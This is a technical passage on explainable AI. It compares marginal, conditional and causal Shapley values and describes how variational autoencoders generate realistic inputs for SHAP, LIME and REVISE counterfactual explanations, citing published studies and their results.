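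Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the definition was wrong. They start from the premise that an attribution should identify what causes the model's output. The direct causes are the numbers that the program receives, as distinct from the things in the world that those numbers measure. A tester can type in a higher income without changing anyone's actual income, and doing so leaves the other inputs as they were. When the tester fixes the known inputs, the missing ones should therefore keep their usual distribution. In the notation of the causal theorist Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a variable instead of merely observing it,

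$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is marginal sampling. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

On this view, the share of 0.2 for $x_2$ is a mistake, because the model ignores that feature. The share still satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game rather than the model, and in the game, knowing $x_2$ changes the value of a coalition. But an auditor could easily conclude from such a share that a lending model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional sampling gave those seven nonzero shares.

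Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, where they took a feature's correct share to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The marginal values were closer to this standard. However, marginal sampling produces exactly that formula for any linear model, so the tests illustrate the argument without adding independent support.

### Impossible inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that features in real data are rarely independent, and that explanations which assume independence can be very wrong. To correct this, they modify Kernel SHAP to estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones.

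Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, object that marginal sampling runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. In census data, for example, it can produce a husband who has never married. Training doesn't constrain the model's outputs for such inputs, so they may be arbitrary, yet the attribution depends on them. In the two-feature example, when only one feature is known, half of the sampled inputs have $x_1 \neq x_2$, compared with 10% of real records. This is harmless if the model ignores $x_2$, but a neural network could return almost anything for these inputs.

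They also point out that models which behave identically on realistic inputs can receive different marginal explanations. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agreed, a model that returns $x_1$ and one that returns $x_2$ would give the same output on every real record. For the case (1, 1), marginal sampling would give all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second. Conditional sampling would give each feature 0.25 in both.

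Frye and colleagues tested the two rules on a task with a known answer, using 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model trained to detect outliers was right every time. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if those five features received the five largest shares.

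With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling had a far lower error rate. Marginal sampling did worse because it creates outliers of its own. If it keeps some features from a point near 0 and fills in the rest from a point near 1, the combined point breaks the pattern even when both original points fit it.

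The test shows a real failure, but it favours conditional sampling in two ways. The researchers generated the data, so they could sample from the true conditional distribution, which users normally have to estimate. They also defined the correct answer by a pattern in the data. A defender of marginal sampling could reply that the model does flag the artificial points, so the shares accurately describe its behaviour, including on inputs that never occur.

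Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, accepts that marginal sampling can query impossible inputs, but considers this a practical problem that better data or models can partly solve. Rozenfeld objects to conditional sampling because it treats correlation as causation. In the two-feature example, if $x_1$ always joins first, the conditional shares are 0.5 and 0, which makes sense if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. If $x_2$ always joins first, they are 0.1 and 0.4, which makes sense if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The ordinary conditional shares, 0.3 and 0.2, average these two cases, as if each feature caused the other.

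This criticism is strong if the shares are meant to describe causes, but weaker if they are meant to describe information, since $x_2$ helps predict the model's output without causing it. Frye and colleagues interpret conditional values roughly this way, as a measure of how much the model depends on the information in each feature.

### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal sampling suits questions about a particular model and conditional sampling suits those about the relationships in the data, so neither is right in general.

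One of their examples is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they used marginal values for the ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, and in such a model a feature's marginal share is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average. Still, the result shows that marginal values identify which inputs to change to get a different score.

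Their other example is a search for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped but that carried similar information. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, since the regression may have kept one gene over another by chance.

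However, an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, whereas the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal sampling is better for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

A test by Frye and colleagues supports the view that conditional values describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These average gains matched the conditional values of the original forest.

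The same test showed that Tree SHAP does not produce conditional values, although its original rule for missing features uses training data. Its results roughly followed the marginal values, with a larger share for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller shares for the others. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the structure of trees, which tend to test the most predictive features first. The two-feature example shows why the rule can miss a correlation. A tree that returns $x_1$ splits only once, on $x_1$. If $x_1$ is missing, Tree SHAP averages the two leaves the same way regardless of $x_2$, so the shares are 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.3 and 0.2.

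Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, also describe this version of Tree SHAP as often severely biased when used to estimate conditional values. The SHAP software's alternative rule for trees explicitly uses marginal sampling.

### One name, many values

Sundararajan and Najmi list nine ways researchers had applied the Shapley value or a close variant to models. Some retrain the model for each subset of features, some use a fixed baseline, and others average over different distributions. The uniqueness theorem holds only for a given value function, so it doesn't determine which of these methods to use.

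Even a small change in how the missing values are sampled can change the shares. Marginal sampling usually takes all the missing values from the same record, which preserves the links among them, but another version draws each feature separately. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are both 0 or both 1, with equal chance. Its average output is 0.5 over real records but 0.25 over separately drawn features. For the case (1, 1), where the model outputs 1, the shares therefore add up to 0.5 when values come from the same record and 0.75 when they are drawn separately.

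Conditional sampling requires even more choices, because few records match a case exactly. Suppose that none of an applicant's values appears in any other record. Once any one feature is known, the applicant's own record is the only match. The first feature added therefore gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and later features get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same share, regardless of how the model uses it. Including records with similar values avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the shares depended on how similar the records had to be.

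"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" recommends a fixed baseline and proves a separate uniqueness result for it using additional axioms. One requires that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should not change its share. Users can also choose the baseline to suit their question. If a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, the baseline can have the applicant's age, so that age gets a share of 0. But there may be no obvious baseline, and each one gives a different explanation.

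In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all packages compute only marginal values, which are much easier to calculate. Their package, shapr, specialises in conditional values and offers two general approaches. One estimates the distribution of the missing features, for instance with a variational autoencoder, and samples from it. The other trains a regression model to predict the black box's output from the known features alone, so it doesn't need to generate any inputs.

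### Bringing in causal knowledge

Neither marginal nor conditional sampling takes account of which features cause which. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, add this information by restricting the order in which features join, an idea that the Priority-Aware Shapley Value later extended. The share of feature $i$ becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

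where $\pi$ is an order, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that join before $i$, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. The usual choice gives equal weight to every order in which causes join before their effects, and zero to the rest. This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. Users don't need a complete causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They can specify a few known relationships and leave the other orders open.

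The researchers applied this to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, always adding age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share of the model's accuracy under ordinary conditional sampling but the largest share after this change, about 3 percentage points. Sex helps to predict features such as occupation and working hours, and its share now includes the accuracy gained from what it indicates about them.

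Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead of the orders:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

The formula looks like that of Janzing and colleagues, but here "do" means changing the feature in the world, not just in the model's input. If changing a feature would also change others, those effects count towards its share. The share can then be split into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through the other features it changes.

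The table shows the results of all four methods on the model that returns $x_1$, for the case (1, 1). Each cell gives $x_1$'s share, then $x_2$'s.

| Why the features are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 |

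When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the asymmetric method gives $x_2$ full credit for its indirect effect, while the causal method averages over both orders and gives it half. If a third factor causes both features, neither comes first in the causal order, so the asymmetric method gives the conditional shares. Heskes and colleagues consider this wrong, because changing $x_2$ would not change $x_1$.

A model of bicycle hire in Washington illustrates the difference between marginal, asymmetric and causal Shapley values. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both with temperatures of about 13°C. Marginal values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, which affects the temperature, and causal values divided the credit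 between season and temperature.

Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a share of 1/4. Adding a zero-strength causal arrow between the features leaves the data and the causal values unchanged, but the asymmetric shares jump to 0 and 1/2. Heskes and colleagues had not yet tested whether people find causal values more useful.

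Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied the prognosis of 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes disease stage often improves its predictions only slightly, which can make genes seem unimportant even though they may affect the outcome through stage. They therefore require genes to join before stage, while age, sex and tumour location can join at any point. They argue that this ordering calls for conditional sampling. The two-feature example supports their argument, because marginal sampling gives shares of 0.5 and 0 whichever feature joins first.

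*Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows how to compute asymmetric values efficiently for certain causal graphs. If one feature causes all the others and nothing else links them, the others are independent once that feature is known, so the rest of the calculation can use methods for independent features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the arrows in a causal graph instead of the features. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to the arrows leading out of it.

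All these methods depend on the causal graph being right. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data and reduces a feature's share if its causal links to the outcome are weak. Users then don't have to supply a graph, but errors in the learned graph carry over into the explanation. Frye and colleagues warned in their 2019 paper that methods for learning causal graphs vary widely in performance.

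Even with a correct graph, users have to decide whether they want to explain the model or the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 for diabetes, plus noise. Ignoring noise, a reading of 129 fits a healthy patient who ate 110 units or a diabetic who ate 10. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore means diabetes is less likely, so carbohydrates appear to count against the disease when conditional Shapley values are used.

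Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating the other features as set by intervention instead of observed, which gives carbohydrates no importance. This is sensible as an account of diabetes, since one breakfast neither causes nor prevents it. But it would be misleading as an account of a good diagnostic model, which needs the size of the breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

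## Variational autoencoders as a source of realistic inputs

Conditional sampling is hard with real records alone because few of them match a case's known features. A generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, learns how the features vary together and then produces as many values consistent with the known features as the calculation requires. A variational autoencoder suits users who have already decided that conditional sampling answers their question, and it can also generate neighbours for LIME.

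### Compressing and rebuilding a record

A VAE relies on the idea that a few hidden variables can account for most of the variation in many features. For example, the length, diameter, height and several weights of an abalone, a marine snail, vary together because they all depend on its size. A VAE trained on these measurements might use one hidden variable for size and another for shape, although nobody labels the variables and they often have no simple meaning.

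Each training step has four parts.

1. The encoder, a neural network, takes a record $x$ and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each hidden variable.
2. The software draws a value $z$ for each hidden variable from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. The decoder, a second network, takes $z$ and returns a distribution for every feature. For a number this is a mean and a standard deviation, and for a category it is a list of probabilities.
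4. The software compares these distributions with the original record and adjusts both networks.

To generate a new record, the user skips the encoder, draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution and runs the decoder. Training maximises the average over all records of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = E_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x \mid z)$ is the decoder's, and $p(z)$ is the prior, usually a standard normal. The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder gives the original record a high probability. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior, and it is zero when the two are the same.

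For one hidden variable and a standard normal prior, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every record, the divergence is zero, but $z$ carries no information about the record. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 identify the record precisely, but the divergence rises to about 3.8. This precision improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 3.8.

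Without the penalty, the encoder could give every record its own isolated spot with almost no spread. The decoder would then rebuild the training records well but return nonsense for the values in between, which are the values that new records come from.

Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the VAE assigns to a real record. Computing it exactly means adding up the contributions of every possible $z$, which is impractical for a neural network. Training instead maximises the objective $\mathcal{L}(x)$, which is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. The random draw of $z$ causes another problem, because training has to measure how each network weight affects the result. In 2014, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling solved this by writing $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise doesn't depend on the network's weights,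 so the effect of changing $\mu$ or $\sigma$ is easy to calculate.

### One network for every coalition

An ordinary VAE generates whole records, but SHAP needs only the missing part of a particular record, and that part differs for each coalition. In *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022) therefore use a VAE with arbitrary conditioning, which Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov had designed to fill gaps in incomplete data. It has three networks: a full encoder $q$ that receives the whole record, a masked encoder $r$ that receives only the known features, and a decoder $p$ that generates the missing ones.

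During training, the software takes a complete record and hides a random set of features. By default it hides each feature with a probability of one half, so all $2^M$ possible masks are equally likely. The objective for known features $S$ and hidden features $\bar S$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, S) = E_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x_{\bar S} \mid z, x_S)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\bigr).$$

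The first term now rewards the decoder for giving a high probability to the true values of the hidden features. In the second term, the masked encoder replaces the fixed prior. The penalty is small when the masked encoder, using only part of the record, returns nearly the same distribution as the full encoder. All three networks also receive the mask as a string of ones and zeros, which distinguishes a hidden feature from one whose value is actually 0.

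Once training is over, the full encoder has done its job. To estimate the value of a coalition, the software runs the masked encoder on the known features and draws $K$ values of $z$ from the result. For each of them, the decoder returns a distribution for the missing features, from which the software draws one set of values. It then runs the black box on the $K$ completed records and averages the outputs:

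$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Suppose a model predicts an abalone's age, and the coalition contains the abalone's length but not its weight or sex. If the abalone is short, most completions will have a low weight, and most will have "infant" as the sex. The decoder draws weight and sex separately, but both depend on the same $z$, so a completion is unlikely to combine "infant" with an adult's weight.

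The main alternative for data with both numbers and categories is ctree, which sorts the training records into groups with a decision tree and samples from the group that matches the known features. It needs a separate tree for every coalition except the empty and full ones, which means 1,022 trees for 10 features and more than a million for 20. The VAE uses the same network for every coalition and changes only the inputs. With $M$ features, each record can also appear under $2^M$ different masks, so a small dataset provides many distinct training examples. This helps explain how Olsen and colleagues could fit a network with 18,724 parameters to as few as 100 records.

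A Gaussian model, which assumes that the features follow a multivariate bell curve, gets every conditional distribution from a single table of means and covariances. For 10 features it has just 65 parameters. The VAE's advantage is that it can also represent skewed distributions, curved relationships and categories.

### Simulations with known Shapley values

Nobody knows the true conditional distributions of real data, so Olsen and colleagues generated data for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. In their first set of simulations, all features were positive, skewed and moderately dependent on each other, and the black box was a random forest with 500 trees. They compared the variational autoencoder with other methods, including marginal sampling, the Gaussian method and a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution but models the dependence between features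 as Gaussian. The table shows the average absolute error of the Shapley values. With 25 or more features, the calculations used 1,000 sampled coalitions.

| Features | Training records | Marginal | Gaussian | Copula | VAE, uniform masks | VAE, matched masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.024 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.046 | – |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.022 | – |
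| 25 | 5,000 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.248 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 0.860 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.518 | 0.184 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.877 | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.689 | 0.147 |

With 5 or 10 features, the VAE had the lowest error at every sample size, although the Gaussian method was nearly as accurate with 10 features and 100 records. With 100 or more features, the standard VAE did much worse than both Gaussian methods. The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which hides sets of features during training as often as they are missing from the sampled coalitions.

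If each of 250 features has an even chance of being hidden, 99.8% of masks leave between 101 and 149 features known. But under the weights that Olsen and colleagues used to sample coalitions, only about 7% of coalitions fall in that range. The standard VAE is therefore trained almost entirely on coalition sizes that the calculation rarely uses. Matching the masks to these weights fixes this, but the VAE still needs plenty of data. With 250 features, it performed worse than both Gaussian methods when trained on 10,000 records and slightly better when trained on 25,000.

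The second set of simulations varied the strength of dependence between features. It also mixed numerical and categorical features, which rules out the Gaussian methods. The black box was a linear model. The table gives the average errors for two numerical and two categorical features and 1,000 training records. The researchers made the categories by cutting correlated normal variables into intervals, and the first column shows the correlation before cutting.

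| Correlation | Marginal | ctree | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.095 | 0.063 |

When the features were independent, marginal sampling was correct by design, and the VAE's error was more than two and a half times as large. A flexible model fitted to a finite sample can find dependence between features that are independent. The VAE became the most accurate method at a correlation of 0.3, although with only 100 records ctree was still more accurate in some of the correlated settings. The VAE was faster when there were many features. With 100 features, half of them categorical, explaining 500 predictions took 4.6 hours of processor time with the VAE and about 40 hours with ctree.

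*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) later compared many more methods and was less favourable to the VAE. In simulations with eight Gaussian features, the Gaussian method and its relatives were usually the most accurate when the features were correlated, as expected when their assumption holds. The VAE and ctree mostly ranked in the middle. The researchers recommend a method like the Gaussian when the user knows roughly how the data are distributed. Otherwise, they suggest either a generative method such as the VAE or a regression model similar in form to the black box.

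In one experiment from the same study, the VAE took 56 seconds to train and about 3 minutes to generate its completions, but running the black box on them took 35 minutes. With 250 predictions, 254 coalitions per prediction and 250 completions per coalition, the black box had to run almost 16 million times.

### Explaining the age of an abalone

An abalone's age is hard to measure because someone has to cut the shell, stain it and count the rings under a microscope. In a 2022 study, Olsen and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the number of rings from the abalone's sex and seven body measurements. Every pair of measurements had a correlation above 0.77.

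For a snail of a given shell weight, marginal sampling produced diameters and meat weights far outside anything in the data, while the VAE and ctree produced values that stayed among the real records. The VAE and ctree also gave similar Shapley values for three example snails, whereas marginal sampling often gave values of a different size and sometimes of the opposite sign. With both the VAE and ctree, sex was the most important feature for one of the three snails. An earlier study of the same data had left sex out because its method could not handle categorical features.

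The true conditional Shapley values for these snails are unknown, so the researchers compared the methods using a score proposed by Frye and colleagues. The score is the average squared difference between the model's prediction for the full record and the estimated value of each coalition, so lower is better. The VAE scored 1.18, ctree 1.27 and marginal sampling 3.57. The score can't reach zero, because a few features rarely determine the whole prediction, and nobody knows the lowest possible value for real data. It can therefore rank the methods but not show how accurate the best one is. It also measures how well a method estimates conditional values, so marginal sampling's shares could still describe the model itself correctly despite the poor score.

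### Learning a coalition's value directly

Frye and colleagues built a similar VAE, with two differences. Their decoder rebuilds the record from the hidden variables without the known features. They also kept a penalty that pulls the full encoder towards a standard normal prior, to encourage a smooth arrangement of records in the latent space. Two hidden variables worked best for their abalone data and sixteen for images of handwritten digits.

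They used this VAE to look for hidden dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when a person's recorded sex changed. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Marginal sampling gave sex an average share of zero in the adjusted network, which would suggest that the penalty had removed the dependence. With the VAE's completions, the two networks had similar explanations, because the adjusted network could still use features that indicate sex.

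Frye and colleagues also tested an alternative that generates no inputs. They trained a second network to predict the black box's output for a full record from only the known features. The network is trained to minimize squared error, and the prediction that does so is the average output given those features, so it learns the coalition's value directly. In the earlier example, where the model returns $x_1$, it would learn to predict 0.9 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the same value that conditional sampling gives. The table compares the methods using the same score as before.

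| Data | Marginal | VAE | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Direct prediction scored best on all four datasets. For drug use, the features were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible score, 0.0436. The VAE closed about half the gap between marginal sampling's score and that optimum, and direct prediction closed 97%. Direct prediction also needed roughly a tenth as many runs of the black box, and its score varied less when the researchers repeated the training. However, it must be retrained for each new black box, while one VAE can be used for every model that uses the same data.

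Pretrained models have since reduced the amount of training the regression approach requires. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so it can handle each coalition in turn. The table shows the best score among the TabPFN versions they tried that treat each coalition as a separate prediction task.

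| Data | Features | Black box | Marginal | VAE | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numbers only | 7 | smooth | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, with sex | 8 | smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | smooth | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | trees | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

TabPFN was slightly better than the VAE on the first three datasets and much faster. On the abalone data with sex included, TabPFN took about 4 minutes on a graphics processor and the VAE took nearly 12 hours on an ordinary processor, so the times are hard to compare. The VAE did better on the other two datasets, where the black boxes were made of decision trees, so their outputs changed in steps. A regression method has to reproduce those steps, whereas the VAE only supplies inputs and the black box computes the outputs. On the wine data,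 a regression that itself used a random forest beat both, with a score of 0.071.

Regression is therefore often the better choice for someone who only wants Shapley values. But it produces only a number for each coalition, not records, so it can't provide neighbours for LIME or examples for a person to inspect. The VAE also has advantages within SHAP. It can train on data with missing values, and Jullum and colleagues recommend it for asymmetric Shapley values with many features when the data doesn't suit a Gaussian or copula method. Their software can also combine methods, such as the VAE when few features are known and a faster Gaussian method when most are known.

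### Errors inherited from the generator

SHAP's guarantees concern only how it divides up the coalition values, so if a VAE generates poor completions, the errors in those values carry over into the shares. For example, for the model that returns $x_1$ and the case (1, 1), the shares are $0.75 - a/2$ for $x_1$ and $a/2 - 0.25$ for $x_2$, where $a$ is the proportion of generated records in which the two features agree.

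| Agreement in generated records | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the VAE misses the link between the features entirely, the shares equal the marginal values. If it exaggerates the link, both features get equal shares, although the model ignores $x_2$. The shares add up to 0.5 in every row, so checking the total can't reveal the VAE's error.

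The last row also shows what happens when a VAE fails to reproduce rare cases. Its objective is an average over the training records, so a pattern found in 1% of them has little influence on training. A VAE with few hidden variables may reproduce the common pattern but not the exceptions. This matters most for unusual people, who may most need an explanation. If an applicant's known features form a rare combination, the VAE was trained on few similar records, and its completions may describe a more typical applicant.

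The decoder of the VAE in the 2022 study draws every number from a normal distribution, so it can generate impossible values, such as a negative weight or a percentage above 100. Olsen and colleagues suggest transforming bounded features before training, for instance by taking logarithms of values that must be positive.

Jullum and colleagues advise users to compare several methods on their own data, and provide software that calculates the score automatically. The method with the best score can still give less accurate Shapley values than another method, because errors in the values of different coalitions may cancel out in the Shapley formula. In one of the 2022 simulations, with 10 features and 1,000 records, the Gaussian method had a slightly better score than the VAE (0.373 against 0.380), but its Shapley values were 33% less accurate.

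### Generating neighbours for LIME

LIME needs slightly altered versions of a case, and a VAE can produce them from its latent space. The encoder converts the case into values of the hidden variables, the software adds small random changes, and the decoder turns each result back into a record. LIME then runs the black box on these records and fits its weighted linear model as usual. For an abalone, changing the hidden variable for size would alter length and weight together, whereas LIME's standard software might combine a tiny shell with a heavy body. The user still has to choose the size of the random changes, which raises the same problem as choosing a kernel width.

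Realistic neighbours should improve fidelity near real cases, since the linear model no longer has to fit the black box's outputs for impossible inputs. Burger tested local models on census data, using altered real records instead of a VAE. Breaking the links between features barely changed the models' error, which suggests that how close the neighbours are to the case matters more than how realistic they are.

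Realistic inputs can also make LIME's coefficients less stable. When two features nearly always move together, a regression has little information about their separate effects. If their correlation is $r$, the sampling variance of each coefficient is $1/(1 - r^2)$ times what it would be if they were independent, other things being equal. The numerical abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89. At that correlation, LIME would need about 4.8 times as many neighbours for equally stable coefficients. This is consistent with the result for photographs, where filling patches with realistic content made LIME's rankings slightly less repeatable than filling them with grey.

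The VAE's reconstruction of the case can differ from the original, for example by moving an unusual income towards the average. LIME would then explain the black box's behaviour around a slightly different person. A simple check is to run the black box on the reconstruction with no random changes. If the prediction differs noticeably from the original prediction, the neighbours are centred in the wrong place.

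## Explaining a classifier through a variational autoencoder's latent space

A VAE can also explain a classifier without LIME or SHAP. The method encodes an input, adjusts its latent code (the values of its hidden variables) until the classifier's prediction changes, and decodes the new code. The result is called a counterfactual explanation. Comparing it with the original input shows one change that is enough to alter the prediction.

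Searching the inputs directly often fails for images, because tiny changes to many pixels can change a classifier's output while looking like noise to a person. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1 by adjusting its pixels, and the result didn't look like any digit. A search over the latent code can reach only images that the decoder can generate.

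### REVISE

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE, which tells people what they could change to get a better decision, such as approval for credit. It looks for the latent code $z$ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, c\bigl(x, G(z)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $G$ is the decoder, $f$ is the classifier and $y'$ is the target class. The first term is high while the classifier gives the target class a low probability. The second is the distance between the original and the decoded version, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The search follows the classifier's slopes, so REVISE works with neural networks but not with random forests, whose outputs change in jumps.

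Suppose a lender's model approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%, and calculates that probability as $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = (\text{income} - \text{debt} - 25)/10$ and income and debt are in thousands. A VAE with one hidden variable, $z$, has learned that people with higher incomes tend to have less debt. Its decoder returns an income of $30 + 10z$ and a debt of $20 - 5z$. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 wants to know what would lead to approval.

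1. Encode the applicant, which gives $z = 0$.
2. Decode $z$, run the model on the result and calculate the slope of the objective with respect to $z$.
3. Move $z$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model approves, then report how the decoded applicant differs from the original.

The table shows how this search progresses. The search uses the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss and squared distance as the distance measure, with $\lambda = 0.001$, and each move is 0.4 times the slope.

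| Moves | $z$ | Income | Debt | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 34.9 | 17.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 38.5 | 15.7 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 41.0 | 14.5 | 54% |

The applicant learns that an income of 41 and a debt of 14.5 would be enough. Income changes by twice as much as debt, although the model gives them equal weight, because the decoder can only change them together in that ratio. Without the VAE, the smallest sufficient change, measured by squared distance, would be 7.5 in each. The sizes of the changes therefore depend on correlations in the data as well as on the classifier, so it would be a mistake to read them as feature attributions.

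Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit-card records. For one client who a neural network predicted would default, it suggested cutting the number of months overdue from 12 to 0.4. It also suggested a highest bill of 1,549 over six months and a latest bill of 2,060, which can't both be true because the latest bill is one of the six. So a VAE makes contradictory records less likely but doesn't rule them out. An older method for linear models, which doesn't use a VAE, suggested raising the same client's latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing their marital status.

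REVISE typically changed nine features, while the older method typically changed two. Some of REVISE's changes may have had little to do with the classifier. For a linear classifier, the average distance between the original and the counterfactual stayed at about 3,607 as $\lambda$ rose from 0.00001 to 10. This suggests that most of the distance came from the VAE's imperfect reconstruction of each client, an error present before the search begins.

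Joshi and colleagues also used REVISE to look for bias in two classifiers that detect hair colour. They had trained one on photographs in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. Counterfactuals for a classifier that has learned this link should change a person's apparent gender along with their hair. A separate gender classifier detected such a change in 17% of cases for one hair classifier and 43% for the other. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the biased classifier, but in their appendix they describe the two training sets the other way round, which would reverse the finding.

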